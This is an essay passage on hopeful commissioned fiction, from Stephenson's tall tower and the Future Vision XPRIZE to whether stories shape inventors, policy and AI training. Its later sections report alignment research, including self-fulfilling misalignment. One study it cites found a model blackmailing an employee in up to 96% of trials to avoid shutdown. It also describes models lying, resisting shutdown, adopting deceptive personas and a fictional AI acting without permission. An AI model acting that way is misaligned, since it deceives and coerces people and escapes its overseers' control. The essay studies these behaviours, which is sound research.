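Stephenson's own contribution began with a proposal by Geoffrey Landis and Vincent Denis for a steel tower 20 kilometers high, about 24 times the height of the Burj Khalifa in Dubai. A rocket launched from the top could carry twice as much as one launched from the ground. Stephenson telephoned Keith Hjelmstad, a professor of structural engineering at Arizona State, to ask whether anyone could build it. In Symmetry's *Sci-fi writers, scientists imagine the future*, Hjelmstad recalls that the height discussed in that first call was only 15 kilometers.

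Hjelmstad started with a simple model, which Project Hieroglyph's *Structural Design of the Tall Tower* (2014) explains. Every piece of steel has to hold up all the steel above it, so thickening the tower to make it stronger also makes it heavier. The total weight of steel is

*W* = *P*(*e*^*µ* − 1), where *µ* = *ρh*/*σ*.

Here *P* is the weight of whatever stands on top, *h* is the height, *ρ* is the weight of a cubic meter of steel, and *σ* is the stress the steel can bear. An ordinary structural steel begins to deform permanently at about 345 million newtons per square meter. With that value and no safety margin, the model gives these results:

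| Height | *µ* | Steel per ton of payload |
|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 0.22 | 0.25 tons |
| 10 km | 2.2 | 8.3 tons |
| 20 km | 4.5 | 86 tons |

Steel twice as strong would bring the 20-kilometer tower down to 8.3 tons per ton of payload, which is why the idea looked possible with high-grade steel. This mattered to Stephenson because people tend to ignore proposals that have to wait for a new material.

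The model leaves out wind, which stopped the project. The tower would stand in the jet stream, and Hjelmstad said engineers did not yet understand it well enough to manage the risk. Kelion reported for the BBC in 2013 that the two men had "hit the pause button" while they re-examined the forces. According to Vice, the design by then called for 985 million tons of steel, more than half of the world's annual production, and would have cost $1 trillion.

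The story, "Atmosphæra Incognita", appeared a year after the pause. In it a billionaire builds the tower, and Stephenson describes the engineering and some of the business. By then, Eschrich writes, the idea was entering Hjelmstad's teaching and research, and students were studying how very tall structures might survive high winds. The group had also grown to include aerospace engineers and architects, according to Project Hieroglyph's *The Tall Tower*. Nobody has started to build the tower. The cost of reaching orbit fell anyway, because SpaceX learned to land and reuse its rocket boosters.

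Stephenson told Kelion that the tower was a "somewhat playful, somewhat serious" way to get people talking about ambitious engineering, and by that standard it succeeded. But Hjelmstad changed his research because a novelist telephoned him, when there was no story to read. The tower is therefore good evidence that putting a writer and an engineer together can start new work, but not for the Hieroglyph Theory's prediction that readers in many laboratories will organize their work around a published story.

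### Film commissions in 2025 and 2026

Newer commissions are much better funded and mostly for film. In 2025 Google and the talent company Range Media Partners started AI on Screen, which pays for short films that portray AI less darkly than Hollywood usually does. One of the first, Michael Keaton's *Sweetwater*, is about a man who visits his childhood home and meets a hologram of his dead mother.

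The largest commission is the Future Vision XPRIZE, which the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis launched in March 2026. His XPRIZE Foundation runs competitions to solve large problems. Diamandis is tired of films such as *Terminator*. "I challenge you to talk about one positive movie about technology," he told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Peter Diamandis offers $3.5 million to filmmakers*. The challenge is easy to meet, since about half of the films that feature AI don't make it a villain, by Stat Significant's count. Diamandis also hopes that AI models will learn from the new films, according to the Foresight Institute's *Peter Diamandis on How AI learned to be a villain from Hollywood*. This theory is separate from the one about engineers.

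XPRIZE's *Lights, Camera, Moonshot* competition asked for "compelling, hopeful visions of humanity’s technology-enabled future". Anyone in the world could enter with a three-minute film or trailer and a written treatment of up to 12 pages, made with any tools, including AI. Google and Range were partners. Salesforce, the investment firm ARK Invest and the games company Xsolla were sponsors, and the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb was a donor. XPRIZE (2026) named Stephenson as one of four judges, along with the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson, the Google vice president Mira Lane, and Rod Roddenberry, whose father created *Star Trek*.

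The Future Vision XPRIZE received more than 2,500 entries. At the ceremony in Los Angeles in September, the judges chose *The Gifted*, a trailer that the independent filmmaker Jeff Synthesized had made alone with AI tools. Synthesized receives $100,000 for the screenplay and $2.5 million toward a feature film. Mega (2026) reports in *AI-Made Sci-Fi Project The Gifted Wins $2.5M Future Vision XPRIZE* that the larger sum is an equity investment. Four runners-up, including *Nobody Dies on Mars*, got $100,000 each.

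In *The Gifted*, an 11-year-old boy uses his late mother's texts, voice and diary to rebuild her as a program. It spreads through the town's networks and "quietly cares for his entire community", according to *Filmmaker Jeff Synthesized Wins Future Vision XPRIZE With 'The Gifted'* (2026), a news summary of Google's announcement. The premise is touching, but it has a serious gap as a picture for engineers to work from, because an AI that acts across a whole town without anyone's instructions is the opposite of Tool AI. Residents would want to know who can read their messages and who can switch the AI off. A feature film has time to address both questions, and doing so would probably improve the story.

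The competition also had trouble with quality control. A partner managed the early review. After complaints about the judging and some of the videos, XPRIZE removed from its YouTube playlist the videos it found inconsistent with its values. It promised to take an active part in the final rounds.

XPRIZE's earlier contests were easier to judge than its film prize. In 2004 it paid $10 million to the first private team to fly a crewed craft to an altitude of 100 kilometers twice within two weeks, and anyone could check the altitude. Judges can choose a good trailer, but no one will know for years whether it leads anyone to build something. The film prize may first affect the entrants, who had to spend weeks thinking about a future they would like. The Existential Hope Podcast's *AI learned to be a villain from Hollywood* offered to put them in touch with Foresight's scientists, which revives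 Hieroglyph's best idea as an option.

Nonprofits such as the Future of Life Institute and Foresight offer much smaller prizes. Future Tense Fiction, a long-running program that also has ties to Arizona State, publishes short stories about technology, each with a response by an expert. The stories don't have to be hopeful.

### Inventors inspired by stories

The case that fiction guides inventors rests mainly on famous examples. Moonshots, the company behind the film prize, says, "The future almost always arrives first as a story," and cites the submarine, the video call and the trip to the Moon. Two of these examples are weaker than they seem, because the technology existed before the story. Jules Verne began publishing *Twenty Thousand Leagues Under the Sea* in 1869, but the French navy had launched a submarine in 1863, and Verne took the name *Nautilus* from one that Robert Fulton had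 built in 1800. Video calls are sometimes traced to *Star Trek*, which first aired in 1966, two years after AT&T opened a public videophone service.

Two better examples involve H. G. Wells. The physicist Leo Szilard read *The World Set Free* in 1932, thought of the nuclear chain reaction the following year, and said that Wells had influenced him. Robert Goddard, who launched the first liquid-fueled rocket, traced his interest in space to *The War of the Worlds*. But neither book is cheerful. The first has a war with atomic bombs, and in the second Martians destroy much of southern England.

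Anecdotes about fiction inspiring inventions, even true ones, leave out the stories that inspired nothing. Suppose a library of science fiction describes 1,000 imaginary devices and people later build 20 of them. A book about those 20 would make the writers look prescient, though 98% of their devices were never built. If engineers also built 2% of comparable ideas that had never appeared in fiction, the stories made no difference. Nobody collects the 980 unbuilt devices, let alone the ideas that never appeared in fiction, so the anecdotes can't show how much fiction helps.

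The Inspiration Theory has the same weakness. A 2018 survey for the Geena Davis Institute found that women who had often watched *The X-Files*, a television series with a female scientist as one of its heroes, were more likely to work in science or technology. But girls who already liked science may have preferred the show. McKee writes in *Our culture needs to defeat dystopia* that the Apollo landings swept record numbers of young people into scientific and technical education. But Apollo was a real achievement that came with hundreds of thousands of jobs. Congress, alarmed by a Soviet satellite, had also begun to pay for more science teaching in 1958, three years before Kennedy's speech.

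### Experiments on readers

Experiments avoid this problem by randomly assigning what people read. In *Environmental Literature as Persuasion* (2020), Schneider-Mayerson, Gustafson and colleagues had Americans read either one of two short stories about climate change or an unrelated story. One of the climate stories was Paolo Bacigalupi's "The Tamarisk Hunter", about a man struggling to make a living in a drought-stricken Southwest. The climate stories made people slightly more concerned about global warming right after reading. A month later, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

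In *Persuasive Effects of Fictional Narratives Increase Over Time* (2007), the psychologists Markus Appel and Tobias Richter put false statements into a story and found that readers believed them more after two weeks than on the day they read them. They suggest that people remember the information but forget where they got it. This is encouraging for anyone who wants a story to have a lasting influence, but it also means that readers may come to believe a story's errors more strongly over time.

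Dark fiction can also change political attitudes. In *It's the End of the World and They Know It*, Calvert Jones and Celia Paris (2018) found that people who read or watched dystopian stories such as *The Hunger Games* became more willing to say that radical and even violent political action could be justified. Footage of real protests did not have the same effect. Diamandis and Stephenson are therefore right to take dystopian stories seriously, but this greater openness to radical action is hard to reconcile with the complaint that such stories paralyze people.

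These experiments probably understate what fiction can do, because an hour with one story is very little compared with a childhood of reading. The Brazilian soap operas that changed family size reached the same viewers nightly for years. The experimenters also measured people's opinions, not which projects or jobs they chose. A university could cheaply run a more relevant test by adapting the experiment with flood-prone towns. Engineering students would read a hopeful story, a warning or the plain facts before proposing their final-year projects.

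### Dark films that moved officials

The clearest case of fiction changing policy is a film about a near-disaster, *WarGames*, which President Ronald Reagan watched in June 1983. In the film, a teenager looking for computer games dials into a military computer and almost starts a nuclear war. As Fred Kaplan tells it in *Dark Territory* (2016), Reagan asked General John Vessey, the highest-ranking U.S. military officer, whether someone could really break into the country's most sensitive computers. A week later, Vessey told him the problem was much worse than he thought. The following year, Reagan signed a directive on the security of government computers.

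Willis Ware, an engineer at the RAND Corporation, had described the danger in a 1967 paper, and the screenwriters consulted him to find out whether their plot was plausible. Reagan could have heard the same facts from experts at any time in his presidency, but he asked because of the film. *WarGames* therefore supports two of Hieroglyph's ideas, that stories can do what reports can't and that writers should work with experts, but it doesn't support the rule against gloomy stories.

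The effect of *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, is harder to judge. Reagan saw it before its broadcast in November 1983 and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". In the same entry he concluded that the country must do all it could to have a deterrent, and new American missiles reached West Germany within days of the broadcast. Four years later he signed a treaty to eliminate them. By then the Soviet Union had a leader who wanted an agreement, so the film can take only part of the credit. About 100 million Americans watched the film, but researchers who surveyed viewers before and after found little change in their opinions on nuclear policy.

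The two films suggest that, for someone with a limited budget, who sees a story matters more than how many people see it. Reagan could order a review of government computers the week after he saw *WarGames*, while most of the 100 million people who watched *The Day After* had no particular action to take in response. A filmmaker with a hopeful picture of AI has a harder task than the makers of either film, because officials know roughly where to start in preventing a break-in but not in bringing about a good future, unless the film includes an institution or policy they could set up.

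### Whether fiction written to a brief can be good

Critics of such commissions object that a writer who has to deliver hope and accurate engineering will neglect everything else. The *Los Angeles Review of Books* critic found the characters in Stephenson's tower story "incidental and piecemeal", complained of long technical passages, and never learned why the billionaire wanted a tower. The same critic thought that Stephenson and Gregory Benford, who wrote about mining asteroids, both flattered the rich by suggesting that everyone would prosper if governments got out of the way. However, the *Publishers Weekly* reviewer of *Hieroglyph* called the tower story's science and narrative "perfectly blended".

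Cramer, who edited the anthology with Finn, told Wooster that its stories revived the tradition of Hugo Gernsback, who founded the first science-fiction magazine in 1926 to teach readers about technology. She said the stories also had a literary quality that Gernsback would not have noticed. Other people's judgments are better evidence of that quality than an editor's praise for her own book. Doctorow's story won the 2015 Theodore Sturgeon Memorial Award for the year's best short science fiction, and the critic who disliked the tower called Schroeder's story masterful. Doctorow and Schroeder worked under the same brief as Stephenson, so it cannot be the main reason his characters are thin.

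Diamandis answers the objection by relying on the filmmaker's convictions. He told Quiroz-Gutierrez that he did not want an AI to write and make a film "without a human in the loop", and that someone with an "impassioned vision" had to drive it. Conviction helps, but a filmmaker who is passionate about a good future can still make a dull film if nothing in it goes wrong. Madeline Ashby's story in *Hieroglyph* is about a town where residents vote on which migrants may stay. The *Los Angeles Review of Books* critic found it more dystopian than utopian, and also one of the best in the book.

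Stephenson has not kept to his own rule. In Washington he said he hoped his next novel would be entertaining enough to make children give up dystopias. That novel was *Seveneves* (2015), in which the Moon breaks apart, its fragments kill nearly everyone on Earth, and the few survivors in orbit solve one engineering problem after another until their descendants can return.

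## Hopeful stories as training text for AI models

Some hopeful stories about AI are now written mainly for AI models to learn from. One small publisher has generated thousands of novels for this purpose, and Peter Diamandis hopes that models will also learn from the films from his competition.

A language model learns in two main stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing, much of it from the internet. In post-training, developers demonstrate or reward the answers and actions they want, which turns the model into a useful assistant. The pretraining text includes summaries of films about killer robots and research papers about AI that deceives its makers. If a model learns from such text how an "AI" usually behaves, it may behave the same way when a developer tells it that it is an AI.

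In 2025, Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, warned in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI* that training on text about misaligned AI might make real models misaligned. A misaligned model acts against what its developers intend, for example by lying to them or resisting shutdown. This effect would be self-fulfilling misalignment. Self-fulfilling alignment is the hopeful counterpart, the hypothesis that models trained on text about well-behaved AI behave better. People often call both "hyperstition", Nick Land's word for ideas that make themselves real. Unlike a bank run, neither effect requires any person to believe the story.

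Models can pick up habits from descriptions. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model on sentences such as "The Pangolin chatbot answers in German" and "Latent AI makes Pangolin". When they told the model it was Latent's AI, it answered in German. Anthropic also found that during training, Claude 4 sometimes took on the character of a deceptive AI from transcripts that the company's researchers had published. Turner nevertheless told Transformer that self-fulfilling misalignment was still "pretty hypothetical".

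### The alignment pretraining experiment

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the first controlled test in *Alignment Pretraining*, a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML. They compared four models, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned), far fewer than the leading models have. Each model learned from about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words), and the main difference was in the text about AI. The first model got ordinary web text. For the second, a filter removed most discussion of AI, about 9% of the documents. The third got ordinary text plus roughly 1% of extra documents about AI behaving badly, and the fourth got a similar addition about AI behaving well.

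Other AI models wrote the nearly 15 million extra documents as research papers, news articles, lectures, science-fiction passages and film summaries. In each one, an AI makes a high-stakes choice, and the text explains the AI's reasons.

Tice and colleagues then gave the models 4,174 questions with two possible answers. In one question, an AI has to design its own successor, and can either make it faithful to the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own values. The misalignment score is the percentage of questions on which a model picks the bad option. The extra documents covered scenarios like those in 2,671 of the questions. The other 1,503 came from a textbook and had no matching documents.

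| Text about AI | Matched questions | Textbook questions | Matched, after post-training | Matched, after post-training, with a prompt to be good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 35% | 34% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% | 31% | 28% |
| Bad behavior added | 51% | 40% | 27% | 21% |
| Good behavior added | 9% | 6% | 13% | 9% |

Adding text about good behavior cut the score from 45% to 9%, and it worked about as well on the textbook questions. All four models then went through the same post-training. The gap between the first and last models shrank from 36 points to 22, or to 25 when the prompt described the model as a "helpful, honest, and harmless AI assistant". Between 60% and 70% of the benefit lasted. Average performance across seven tests of general ability fell by only 2 to 4 points.

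The harm from ordinary text is less certain than the benefit of the added text. A model that guessed at random would score 50%, so a score of 45% could come from a model with hardly any preference as well as from one that has learned to act like a villain. The results for added text about bad AI are also hard to explain. After post-training, the model trained on such text throughout scored better than the ordinary one. When Tice and colleagues added the text only near the end of pretraining, the model scored worse than the ordinary one, at 46% against 35%.

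Good text was effective even when added late. Using about 500 million tokens of it in the last 1% of pretraining led to a score of 15% after post-training, close to the 13% from using eleven times as much throughout pretraining. Developers could therefore try the method on a model they already have.

The largest doubt concerns the test. Tice and colleagues made an average of about 2,800 good documents for each matched question, so the model was trained on a large amount of text about the same topics it was tested on. The textbook questions were a fairer test, but they had the same format and covered similar dangers. Choosing the right answer is also much easier than behaving well during a long task. And post-training can achieve similarly low scores without the added stories. OLMo-2 7B, a public model of about the same size, scored 8% with the same prompt to be good, although the comparison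 is rough because its training differed in other ways.

### Five thousand novels and a benevolent being

The best-known attempt to put the idea into practice started as a joke. In 2025, the AI Futures Project, a group that writes scenarios about advanced AI, argued in a post that self-fulfilling misalignment was not a serious worry. It added that if the problem were real, developers could solve it by giving an AI a million stories about good AI. Aaron Silverbook, who runs an "AI fiction publishing house", took up the suggestion. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) lists a $5,000 grant to cover Silverbook's computing costs for producing about five thousand novels in which AI behaves well. Scott Alexander, who awards the grants, had helped write the AI Futures Project's post.

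Silverbook's stated aim was to *Flood the internet with stories about AI being nice*. In *Silicon Morality Plays*, he explains that AI models are bad at keeping track of a plot and stopping at the right point, so he had them retell public-domain stories. In his version of *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, Huck has a helpful AI companion who does not turn evil later in the story. The models also added three random plot devices to each book for variety.

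Silverbook's next project avoided the word "AI". A model's training data already includes a great deal about AI, good and bad, but nothing about a newly invented being. His team generated stories about a kind of angel that loves humanity and follows Anthropic's principles for its AI even under pressure. Developers could then train a model on the stories and tell it that it was one of these beings. Silverbook wrote beforehand that he did not really expect this to work.

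Tice and colleagues tested both kinds of fiction, adding 5,219 long stories with friendly AI characters to one model's training and 28,872 stories about the benevolent being to another's. Both did much worse than the documents from the main experiment. The model trained on stories about the being scored better than the ordinary model when the prompt described it as such a being. But its other training text had gone through the filter, which improves the score by itself, so the stories may account for only part of the improvement.

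The results may have been poor because most of the text in novels is about scenery, plot and other characters. In the forum discussion of *Alignment Pretraining*, one of the researchers estimated that the stories about the being had perhaps a twentieth as much direct description of how to behave as the documents did. Another possible reason is that the documents resembled the test and the novels did not. To test these explanations separately, researchers could write short stories and dry articles about the same scenarios, with the same number of words about the AI's choices, and compare their effects.

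### OpenAI's test on a larger model

In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), OpenAI repeated part of the experiment with three versions of a model about the size of o4-mini, a reasoning model it released in 2025. It trained one version on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about good AI, another on the same number about bad AI, and the third on neither. It then trained all three to reason about mathematics and code. OpenAI left out safety training because it could have hidden the documents' effect.

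On the two-choice questions, the three versions scored in the expected order, though the differences were smaller than in the original experiment. In more realistic conversations, the version trained on text about good AI and the one trained on text about bad AI usually scored about the same, and both scored at least as well as the version trained on neither. In tests where the model worked as an agent, the average scores did not differ significantly. On a test of concern for human wellbeing, the version trained on text about bad AI did best.

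Stories about bad AI did not make the model behave worse, as they should have if models simply copied the characters they read about. OpenAI suggests that both sets of documents made the model more alert to the ways an AI can go wrong, which then helped it learn good behavior. If so, warnings would train a model about as well as hopeful stories. The documents about good AI did work better in one important case, a scenario that tempts the model to blackmail someone. OpenAI also tested only one set of documents about good AI, so other hopeful text might work better.

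### Anthropic's stories and ethical advice

The strongest evidence that stories can help comes from Anthropic's effort to stop its models from blackmailing people in tests. In one scenario, an AI that handles a company's email learns that an employee is about to shut it down and is having an affair. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail in up to 96% of trials.

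In *Teaching Claude Why*, a longer technical account, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute this to a gap in post-training. Most of Claude 4's safety training consisted of conversations, so the model had little guidance on how to act when it had tools and nobody was watching. They think the model treated the scenario as the start of a dramatic story and acted as AI characters usually do. In a related test about sabotaging research, the model behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

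Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written account of the character it wants Claude to have, and on fiction about AI that lives up to it. Training on a large set of both lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a separate comparison, adding about 12,000 stories to the documents cut bad behavior by a factor of 1.3 to 3. None of these stories was specifically about blackmail. Many showed an AI staying calm in an ordinary difficult conversation, setting boundaries or handling self-criticism. Models that started out better behaved also remained better behaved than the others through a later stage of training.

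Training on examples of ethical reasoning produced the most impressive result. Kutasov and colleagues first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptation in scenarios like those in the test, but bad behavior fell only from 22% to 15%. It fell to 3% when the examples also explained the AI's values and reasons, and to about 1% with a larger set of these examples. They then tried conversations in which the AI gives thoughtful advice to a person facing a dilemma. Three million tokens of these conversations worked as well as 85 million tokens of examples that closely resembled the test.

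Advice cut bad behavior by about 95%, while documents and stories cut it by about 71%. But these results came from different starting models and different tests, and Kutasov and colleagues did not compare stories and advice directly. The two methods also overlap. Kutasov and colleagues used fiction partly because a narrator can describe what a character is thinking, including why it refuses to do something wrong. A story in which a robot declines to read its owner's letters shows one good action. If the narrator adds that the robot is curious about the letters but thinks the owner has a right to keep secrets, a model could apply that reasoning to medical records too.

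These experiments do not show that bad stories caused the blackmail. Good stories might reduce blackmail even if the model learned about it elsewhere, such as from crime novels or office gossip.

### How easily later training can override stories

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) show in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* that it can take very little to undo the effect of such text. They invented a world in which an AI dispatcher assigns crews to trading voyages. The dispatcher can follow a charter that shares the work fairly among qualified crews, or always hire the cheapest crew. They trained a large model on 190 million tokens of text about dispatchers who follow the charter, and then on 8,192 practice cases in which the fair choice was also the cheapest.

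When Baines and colleagues tested the model on cases where the two choices differed, it followed the charter 90% of the time. They then repeated the training but replaced 164 of the practice cases (2%) with cases that rewarded hiring the cheapest crew. The model followed the charter only 13% of the time after this training, but in conversation it still described and endorsed the charter about as often as before.

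The model read about all seven clauses of the charter but practiced only five. It obeyed the other two 53% of the time, while a model that had never read about them did so 19% of the time. The benefit shrank when Baines and colleagues replaced examples of AI obeying those two clauses with general descriptions of AI that obeys them. This suggests that a writer should show an AI acting well in a particular situation instead of just calling it kind.

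An invented charter is probably easier to override than ordinary morality, because no other text in a model's training supports it, while people have written about honesty and kindness for thousands of years. But companies also train models on huge numbers of tasks that reward getting a result, and some of those will reward cutting corners. *Constitutional midtraining*, another study from 2026, tested more familiar principles and found mixed results. Training on text about these principles made models less likely to use blackmail after later training, but an early advantage in resisting pressure soon faded.

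Geodesic Research, the nonprofit behind the original experiment, still thinks such text can give models a better start, and says that leading companies now use similar methods. It accepts that these methods are "not a one-size-fits-all solution" once companies apply their full post-training.

### A drop in the ocean

The skeptical post that led to Silverbook's grant, AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, was a reply to people who feared that writing about dangerous AI would help bring it about. Its main argument is that post-training matters far more than pretraining. Claude was pretrained on many stories about murderous robots but mostly acts like the assistant Anthropic trained it to be. The group also expects companies to spend a growing share of their computing power on training models to solve hard problems, which could teach the models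 to seek success and power regardless of what text they were pretrained on.

Later evidence partly supports this. OpenAI's results fit it well, as does the ease with which Baines and colleagues changed a model's behavior. Anthropic's experience suggests an important exception, because pretraining may matter most in situations that post-training didn't cover. But Anthropic also found that a small amount of good advice could cover more of those situations, so stories are not the only remedy.

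The post's practical objection is that any single story is a tiny fraction of the text that models learn from. Tice and colleagues' extra text made up about 1% of the total. A novel of 100,000 words is roughly 130,000 tokens, so for a model that learns from 15 trillion tokens, 1% would be more than a million novels. The 500 million tokens that worked at the end of pretraining equal fewer than 4,000 novels. Silverbook wrote more than that, but a developer would have to choose to use that text at that stage. Someone who wants to influence AI models this way would therefore do better to write for the few people who select training text, since posting stories online and hoping they end up in training data will achieve very little.

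Developers can also filter out text about AI behaving badly, which the AI Futures Project thinks is more sensible than asking everyone to stop discussing the danger. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, filtering helped much less than adding examples of AI behaving well. One of the researchers pointed out in the forum discussion that a model that had read nothing about misaligned AI would be worse at advising governments on it. Developers could instead leave such stories in and label them as examples of bad behavior.

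The post's last objection is that nobody should build a superintelligence whose behavior depends on such details. It compares doing so to locking ourselves in a self-driving car whose destination depends on the sum of all human writing, and then begging people not to mention Death Valley. This is a good reason not to rely on stories for safety, but they could still be a low-effort extra precaution.

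### Good AI characters and good societies

These experiments all measured how an AI behaves, and none varied the society around it. In Silverbook's *Huckleberry Finn*, Huck's AI companion is kind and loyal, but the original novel is set in a part of America where slavery is legal. A model might learn good conduct from such a companion without learning anything about a better society. Conversely, a detailed plan for taxing AI companies and paying every citizen a dividend could be an excellent positive vision without covering what an AI should do when it finds compromising emails.

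A hopeful story can set a bad example for a model. In *The Gifted*, which won Diamandis's competition, a program starts caring for residents without asking them first. A developer who wants AI to stay within its permissions would have good reason to leave the story out of the training text, or to add a scene in which the program asks.

The results of training AI models on hopeful stories would not be evidence for or against the claim that the futures people picture guide their societies. That claim depends on people finding a picture credible and acting on it together, but a developer can train a model on a novel that no one has read. And a story that has no effect on a model might still persuade a voter or an engineer.

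The two questions would be connected if models trained on descriptions of good societies influenced the people who use them. Researchers could test this by training two models on stories in which the AI characters behave equally well, but including detailed, workable institutions in only one model's stories. They could then ask people to plan their town's future with the help of one model or the other, and compare the plans.

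## Whether hopeful visions breed complacency

A story that improves an AI model's behavior could still make human readers complacent if it leads them to think the hard part is over. Critics of positive visions can state this worry as an argument with three premises.

1. A vivid picture of a good future makes people feel that it is likely or already won.
2. People who feel this way do less about the dangers.
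3. The good future depends on people dealing with the dangers.

If all three premises are true, hopeful visions make the futures they describe less likely. Supporters of positive visions mostly accept the third, since they say that great outcomes are not guaranteed. The disagreement is about the other two. Psychologists have tested both, though usually in areas such as exams, charity and climate change rather than AI.

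A vision could make some readers complacent and still do more good than harm. Suppose 1,000 people read one, and 100 of them already spend ten hours a month on AI safety. If those 100 become complacent and cut their hours by a fifth, AI safety loses 200 hours a month. Persuading 20 of the other 900 to start giving ten hours a month each would make up for the loss. Complacency is therefore a bigger danger when most readers already work on the problem than when most have never thought about it.

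### Hope, expectation and positive fantasy

People can think positively about the future in several ways, and the evidence differs for each. Suppose a woman whose father has Alzheimer's reads a story in which AI has found a cure by 2040. If she judges a cure likely, she has a positive expectation. If she wants one and thinks it possible, she can hope for it even if the odds are poor. If she enjoys picturing her father recognizing her again, she is having a positive fantasy, whatever she thinks of the odds.

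In *The Motivating Function of Thinking About the Future*, Oettingen and Mayer (2002) followed four groups of people facing a difficult task and found that expectations and fantasies were associated with opposite results. One group was 83 male students in Munich about to finish their degrees, who rated their chances of finding a suitable job and reported how often they had positive and negative daydreams about starting work. Two years later, Oettingen and Mayer reached 40 of them and asked how the search had gone. The other groups were American students with a crush on someone, students about to take an exam, and patients awaiting a hip replacement.

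The table gives some of the correlations. Each one controls for the other way of thinking, so the figures for fantasy compare people with similar expectations.

| Group | Outcome | Positive expectation | Positive fantasy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduates | Job offers | 0.41 | −0.39 |
| Graduates | Applications sent | −0.04 | −0.40 |
| Students with a crush | Started a relationship | 0.55 | −0.23 |
| Exam students | Effort at studying | 0.20 | −0.25 |
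| Exam students | Improvement in grade | 0.21 | −0.16 |
| Hip patients | Movement in the new joint | 0.27 | −0.43 |

Oettingen and Mayer argue that people who enjoy a success in their imagination feel less need to work for it and don't prepare for obstacles. The graduates who daydreamed most happily did send fewer applications. But without controlling for expectations, the correlations of fantasy with grades and with relationships shrink to −0.10, which could easily be due to chance. People who picture things going wrong may also be more conscientious to begin with, in which case the fantasies themselves did no harm.

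The favorable findings about positive expectations do not carry over well to AI. A graduate who expects to find a job is partly judging her own abilities, and people with strong abilities tend to succeed. The confident graduates got more offers without sending more applications. Someone who expects AI to go well is mostly judging other people, such as engineers and legislators. If she thinks they are handling the problem well, she has a reason to leave it to them.

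### Experiments on positive fantasies

To test whether fantasies reduce effort, researchers have to assign them at random. *Positive fantasies about idealized futures sap energy* (Kappes and Oettingen, 2011) reports four experiments that did this. In one, 164 women imagined wearing beautiful high-heeled shoes. Half then imagined how much everyone admired them, while the other half questioned whether the shoes were so wonderful. Systolic blood pressure, which rises when people prepare for effort, fell by 1.7 points in the first group and rose by 0.2 in the second. The difference is tiny, and a daydream about shoes doesn't call for effort.

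In another of the experiments, one closer to everyday life, students imagined either that everything in the coming week would go really well or simply what the week would be like. Those who imagined an ideal week felt less energetic right away, and a week later they reported having coped less well. The sample was small, with 49 students at the start and 40 at the end. Six of the 23 in the ideal-week group did not return, compared with three of the 26 in the other group, so the groups may no longer have been comparable.

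The closest test of the complacency argument concerns a public crisis. In *Positive fantasies dampen charitable giving when many resources are demanded*, Kappes, Sharma and Oettingen (2013) had 81 students read about people in Sierra Leone who had no pain medication, then imagine the crisis as solved. Half pictured the most positive thing about the solution as vividly as they could, and half described the new situation factually. The researchers then asked for a donation of either $1 or $25. In a later experiment, 172 American adults did the same exercise about flooding after Hurricane Irene and were asked to watch either 5 or 60 minutes of advertisements to pay for sandbags.

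| Request | Agreed after a positive fantasy | Agreed after a factual description |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 75% | 55% |
| $25 | 5% | 29% |
| 5 minutes | 91% | 84% |
| 60 minutes | 45% | 65% |

The fantasy made people less willing to make a large contribution but not a small one. In a third experiment, when students learned that the charity still had most of its work ahead, those who had pictured the crisis solved offered an average of about 4 minutes a week, compared with about 38 for those who had crossed out letters on a page. Kappes and colleagues suggest that the fantasy makes a demanding request seem too demanding. They also mention another possible reason, that somebody else would solve the problem in an ideal world.

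These results are less solid than the percentages suggest. In the $25 groups, one student out of 20 agreed after the fantasy and six out of 21 agreed after the factual description, so the gap depends on five people. An exact test, which suits such small groups, gives a 9% chance of a result at least that unusual if the fantasy made no difference. The other two experiments were also near the usual threshold for significance, one just inside it and one just outside. Three similar results are stronger evidence than one, but a larger study could easily find a much smaller effect.

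Kappes and colleagues expect fantasies to be useful for collecting signatures or newsletter subscribers, because those require almost nothing of people. If this pattern holds for organizations that publish positive visions, Existential Hope's large newsletter audience is poor evidence that its visions move people to do anything harder, such as leaving a well-paid job to work on AI safety. Much of the work that would make AI safer is similarly demanding.

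Oettingen co-wrote all of these studies, as well as the one in which Sevincer and colleagues found that hopeful speeches preceded economic decline. Her later work suggests the same. Oettingen, Mayer and Portnow (2016) examined whether positive fantasies go with fewer symptoms of depression at the time but more later. PsyPost's *Positive fantasies about the future predict symptoms of depression* summarizes one of their studies. Among 148 students, those with more positive fantasies went on to get lower grades, and lower grades predicted symptoms two months later. That study is also correlational.

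Other researchers have found similar effects in the laboratory. Kappes and Oettingen cite a 1996 experiment in which people who imagined a perfect game of darts scored worse than people who imagined missing and correcting their aim. In another, from 1981, people who imagined failing at a word puzzle did better than those who imagined succeeding. But Oettingen and Mayer report that this result reversed when participants first had to estimate how well they would do. Asking people to judge their chances may stop them from simply enjoying the imagined success. If so, the forecasting questions that Metaculus published alongside the AI Pathways scenarios could protect readers from complacency as well as test the scenarios.

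### Utopias that motivate and utopias that do not

Daydreams about one's own life may work differently from pictures of a better society, because people who picture a better society may notice what is wrong with their own. The sociologist Ruth Levitas described three functions of utopias. They can move people to change their society, give them a standard for criticizing it, or compensate them for its faults by offering an escape, and only the last would breed complacency.

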